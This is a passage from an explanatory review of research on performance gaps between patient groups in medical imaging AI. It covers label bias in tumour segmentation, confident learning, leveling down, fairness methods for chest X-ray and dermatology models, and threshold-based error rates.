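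The expert outlines are not fully independent either. Experts made 1,095 of the 1,506 outlines by correcting automated ones, and Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations* that this may have introduced bias. If the experts left more errors uncorrected in one age group, even the gap of 0.040 would be inaccurate.

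The differences between the experiments are also uncertain. Dice scores varied so much between patients that the gap of 0.040 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, which covers every gap in the table. Comparing the models patient by patient might distinguish them better, but Parikh and colleagues do not report such a comparison. In another experiment, they replaced the best expert outlines of older patients with automated ones, and the gap was 0.057. They did not consider this a meaningful change, though the change is about as large as the increase they attribute to the biased ruler.

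A group can be "harder to learn" without having a higher irreducible error. Tumors in the youngest group were 66 percent larger on average and varied more in size. A network may need more examples of such varied tumors, in which case the remaining gap is partly due to estimator variance. The team did not test whether more data from young patients would narrow the gap, and did not measure breast density, the usual explanation for it.

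*The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which teams trained models on the same dataset. The organizers tested the models on patients from Spain, Poland and Lithuania, whose tumors four clinicians had newly outlined. Twenty teams entered the outlining task. The organizers found no systematic differences by age, breast density or menopausal status, but models scored lower on small tumors. This counts against a large age effect that holds everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because only 50 of the 574 European patients were under 40. If scores varied as much as in the earlier study, a gap of 0.04 would be about the size of its standard error.

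### Looking for label bias without clean labels

Most datasets have no second, better set of labels to compare with. Parikh, Frank and colleagues adapted a method called confident learning to look for biased outlines without one, in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026). They divide the images into five parts and predict the outlines in each part with a network trained on the other four. They then flag pixels where the network's confident prediction differs from the label. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average that the network assigns to that label on pixels that already have it.

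For each image, the researchers divide the number of flagged pixels by the area that either outline covers to get a suspected error rate. They average this rate within each group and check whether the labels tend to be too large or too small.

They first tested the method on 30,000 photographs of faces, where they could add errors themselves. They shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1 percent with no added errors, 9.3 percent when a quarter of the women had shrunken outlines and 15.0 percent when half did. For men it stayed at around 3 percent. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

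Ordinary scores were misleading on the same photographs. When the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50 to 75 percent, the measured gap between the sexes in overlap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, even though the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

The method works because the network is trained on enough good outlines to detect the bad ones. When all the women's outlines were too small, the network began to learn the error and the warning signs weakened. The same problem arises with the 30 undiagnosed women, because once a model has learned the error, its predictions match the faulty records. The method also missed a subtle bias in images of cells, where one style of outline was about 4 percent larger than the other.

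On photographs of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin before the researchers added any bias. The gap could mean that labels are worse for darker skin or that lesions on it are harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may come from the model's own errors, poorly calibrated probabilities or real differences in difficulty. They suggest using a small set of verified labels to confirm any bias the method appears to find.

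## What do the authors recommend, and how have other researchers responded?

Petersen and colleagues advise developers to check that a performance gap is real, then find its cause, and only then choose a remedy. The order matters because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, a more flexible model helps a group whose pattern the old model was too simple to capture, but it can hurt a small group whose predictions already vary widely from one training set to another.

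A gap may not be real if it comes from faulty labels, from patient selection, or from something like age that differs between the groups. Comparing smaller subgroups, such as older women with older men, can reveal an effect of age. Labels are harder to check, because the data alone can't show whether doctors diagnosed one group differently or its patients really were healthier. Settling this sometimes requires a dedicated experiment, but the authors also recommend consulting medical experts, comparing the labels with other measures of health, or re-examining a sample of records. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, for example, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist relabel 1,200 X-ray reports that a program had marked as showing no disease.

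For the next two steps, the article matches causes to ways of recognizing and treating them:

| Cause | Effect | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels or patient selection | Estimator bias, misleading test scores | Ask medical experts, compare labels with other health measures, collect better labels | Predict a different outcome, or use training methods that tolerate biased data |
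| The same inputs imply different risks in different groups | Estimator bias | See whether balancing the groups or training separate models helps | Train separate models, or add inputs that explain the difference |
| The model is too simple, or the groups' inputs differ | Estimator bias | See whether balancing the groups or using a more flexible model helps | Use a more flexible model |
| The group is small and the model very flexible | High estimator variance | Measure the model's uncertainty, and plot performance against the number of patients | Add patients from the group, or constrain the model more |
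| The task is harder in one group | High irreducible error | Estimate the uncertainty that more data can't remove, and plot performance against the number of patients | Add or replace measurements, or change the task or the target population |

The authors warn that these methods "do not come with guarantees" and that their list of causes is incomplete. Plotting performance against the number of patients, for example, can't always identify the cause. If a group's error is still falling as the training set grows, more patients will probably help. If it has leveled off, the task may be harder for that group, but the model may also be too simple or the labels wrong. If a random 10 percent of labels are wrong, the measured error for patients with true risks of 0.1 and 0.9 levels off at about 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 instead of 0.09, so an easy task looks like a harder one. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge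 that all their methods for diagnosing the cause rely on correct labels.

Some of the remedies also have drawbacks. Separate models are each trained on data from fewer patients, which increases estimator variance. Changing the target population can close a gap by leaving out the patients who are hardest to predict, without helping them. Researchers have proposed methods that decide during data collection which group to sample next, but the authors expect these to be hard to use in medicine. Their most practical recommendation for now is still to collect diverse and representative data.

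### Leveling down

In the earlier example, an algorithm could equalize the Brier scores of groups A and B only by worsening A's from 0.09 to 0.21. To equalize accuracy, it would have to lower A's from 90 to 70 percent, for instance by replacing half of A's predictions with coin tosses. Out of every 1,000 patients in A, 200 more would then get a wrong diagnosis.

The new test for group B, by contrast, cut B's error to 0.09. Even if a hospital could give it to only half of B's patients, chosen at random, B's error would fall to 0.15. That would halve the gap without making predictions worse for anyone.

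Petersen and colleagues consider leveling down especially questionable in medicine and reject many popular fairness methods because of it. Their evidence includes the study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained networks on two large chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, to predict pneumothorax, fractures or the absence of any disease. Zhang's team compared nine methods for making such predictions fairer by race, sex and age.

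Some of these methods aimed to give all groups the same true positive and false positive rates. Three of them added a training penalty for differences between groups in the scores of patients with the same diagnosis. With a strong enough penalty, the rates became equal, but AUROC dropped sharply and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. Predictions got worse for every group, including those the method was meant to help. Other methods gave extra weight to the patients or groups with the worst predictions. None of them outperformed simple balancing, in which the network is trained on equal numbers of examples from each group.

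This supports the article's warning about fairness algorithms only indirectly, because the three penalty methods equalized error rates, whereas the article is about overall performance.

### The skin disease example

The article gives one example of leveling up that worked, from a 2022 study of skin disease. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues took existing models that performed differently by skin color and trained them further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. According to Petersen and colleagues, this strongly reduced the differences.

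The study introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 images that deliberately includes many people with very light and very dark skin. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), reported that existing models performed worse on these images than on their original test sets. Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop. One of the models was trained on images from the same clinics as DDI, so differences between clinics were an unlikely explanation. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced both the gap and the benefit of further training. It also reported a similar gap between images with high and low contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, and further training narrowed that gap too.

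It is less clear how much of the original gap came from skin tone. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports only a small effect of skin tone in the DDI dataset, and cites an earlier study of a commercial system in which the mix of skin conditions explained differences in error better than demographics did. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC by skin type in any of eight dermatology models. But their test sets were too small to rule out a moderate gap, because a difference typically had to exceed 0.074 to be distinguishable from chance.

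The example is good evidence that better data can level up performance. Petersen and colleagues present it as a way of dealing with differences in task difficulty, which it doesn't quite show. The models still received only an image, and further training on the same kind of input cannot lower irreducible error as the article defines it. The improvement must have come from lower estimator bias or variance, thanks to more images of dark skin, better labels or both. The article doesn't describe any case in which a new measurement made a hard prediction easier.

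### How others have used the article

By July 27, 2026, the academic database Scopus had counted 30 citations of the article. Some come from the authors' own later work. For example, *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents software for comparing a model's performance across many small subgroups, which helps with the first step that Petersen and colleagues recommend.

In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) cite the article for the idea of leveling up, and for the point that better algorithms will not always help when a task is much harder in one group. They repeat the article's X-ray example, then cite later evidence from Weng and colleagues against an anatomical explanation, without taking a side. They describe leveling down as an unsolved problem. Ferrante has ties to the article, having co-written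 the X-ray study it opens with and another paper with Petersen, Ganz and Feragen.

Ferrante and Echeveste point out that a model may perform well on a disadvantaged group because its patients were diagnosed late. People with poor access to care often reach a doctor when their disease is more advanced and easier to see on a scan. Petersen and colleagues list the stage of disease among the things that affect task difficulty, but they discuss these as reasons for worse performance.

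The more serious challenges to the article's argument come from researchers who were not replying to it. Pfohl and colleagues do not cite the article, nor do Lotfinia and colleagues or the two texts by Jones and his co-authors discussed below.

### Should the best model perform equally well?

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider groups that differ in their inputs, in how common the disease is, in how it shows up in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, even with unlimited data that represent every group properly.

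A made-up example shows why. Every patient has a risk of either 0.1 or 0.5, and the model predicts each risk correctly, using the same rule for everyone. The lower-risk group has 80 percent of its patients at 0.1 and 20 percent at 0.5, while the higher-risk group is split evenly. Irreducible error is 0.09 for patients at 0.1 and 0.25 for patients at 0.5, so it averages 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122 in the lower-risk group and 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.170 in the higher-risk group. The table also shows what happens if a hospital flags everyone with a risk above 0.3.

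| Measure | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.122 | 0.170 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ill patients flagged | 56% | 83% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 12% | 36% |

The higher-risk group has a worse Brier score and worse accuracy but a slightly better AUROC. The article treats these as interchangeable measures of overall performance, but here, which group the model serves better depends on the measure.

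Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a comparison that weights patients so that the groups have the same mix of risks. If patients with a risk of 0.1 counted for 80 percent of the higher-risk group, its Brier score would match the other group's, at 0.122, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. They acknowledge that a bad model can also pass this test. For example, a model that predicted 0.3 for everyone would have equal Brier scores in both groups after weighting.

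Much of this is already in the article. Petersen and colleagues write that there is no reason to expect even an optimal model to perform equally well for all groups, and they warn that age can create a misleading performance gap between the sexes. They differ from Pfohl and colleagues mainly in emphasis, because they still regard near-equal performance as the goal.

The example is compatible with that goal if a better measurement exists. A test that split the patients with a risk of 0.5 evenly into risks of 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce the error to 0.09 in both groups. But the test would be just as useful for a patient at 0.5 in the lower-risk group as for one in the higher-risk group. To find patients who need more tests, developers would therefore do better to look for uncertain predictions than for groups with poor scores. The article hints at this approach when it mentions algorithms for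 choosing which patients should have a costly extra measurement.

### Which differences should a model use?

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can judge a gap from the data alone. They describe three ways in which medical datasets can differ between groups. A disease may be more common in one group, it may look different there, or doctors may label it differently. Each difference can have a cause that the model should take into account or one that it should ignore. The paper appeared as a preprint in the same month as the article and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

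For example, Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people. This will be true wherever a hospital uses the model, so the model should use signs of age in a brain scan. In a dataset of skin lesions, a disease may seem more common in one racial group only because its members have different access to dermatology clinics. A model that learned this difference would overestimate or underestimate risk elsewhere. Both datasets would show a link between group and disease, but the model should use only the first link. Jones and colleagues therefore ask developers to identify where a difference comes from, decide with an ethicist whether the model should use it, and only then choose methods and measures.

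Petersen and colleagues accept part of this. They write that label bias cannot be observed in ordinary data, and they define task difficulty for the patients the model will serve. The two teams also agree that a disease that looks different in two groups need not be equally predictable in both. But the article's table sorts problems by the type of statistical error they cause, and gives no procedure for deciding whether a model should rely on a real difference between groups.

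Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, use the same reasoning to explain why one family of fairness methods has repeatedly given disappointing results. These methods remove all information about a patient's group from the model's internal representation of an image. A well-trained ordinary model keeps such information only if it helps to predict the labels. If future patients resemble those in the training data, removing it can only make predictions worse.

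However, removing the information may help if the training data contain a bias that future patients will not have. Jones and Glocker trained models on deliberately biased data and tested them on unbiased data. These methods improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without lowering it for the other when a network could easily tell the groups apart in the images, but made accuracy substantially worse for both when it could not. Algorithms can therefore sometimes level up performance when the problem is biased training data rather than a harder task. This is consistent with the article, whose table includes training methods that tolerate biased data.

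### Error rates at a shared threshold

The article sets aside true positive and false positive rates because developers can trade one for the other by moving the alarm threshold. A study by Lotfinia and colleagues shows that this leaves out a lot. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image networks with 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80 percent of cases in a validation set. They then compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals for which they had data on race.

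| Hospital dataset | Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | Median difference in false alarms per 100 images without the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 |

Chance alone would produce differences of about 4 and 3 false alarms per 100. The AUROC comparison could have missed real differences, because in MIMIC-CXR a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be distinguishable from chance, and the median was 0.060. When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models did show a significant race difference in AUROC. These gaps may have come from differences between hospitals, which supports the article's advice to check for such factors first.

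Fewer false alarms usually came with more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13 out of 100 images without the finding from Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 28 out of 100 from White patients. But they detected only 50 out of 100 findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70 in White patients. AUROC alone would not have shown this. Sutariya and Petersen had found a similar pattern in a single network, where one of the two error rates differed significantly by race but AUROC did not.

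Petersen and colleagues concede that other aspects of performance may matter as much as those they study. Their reason for leaving out error rates is mathematically sound, but it assumes that someone will adjust the threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds would help.

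Separate thresholds are not always appropriate. In the example with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, the model flags 36 percent of healthy patients in the higher-risk group and 12 percent in the lower-risk group, although every predicted risk is correct and AUROC is nearly equal. Equalizing those rates would mean treating two patients with the same risk differently because of their group. But if the model overestimates risk in one group, a separate threshold or a correction to its probabilities would fix the error. A hospital cannot tell these two situations apart from AUROC and error rates. It would have to compare predicted risks with how often patients in each group turn out to have the disease, using reliable labels.
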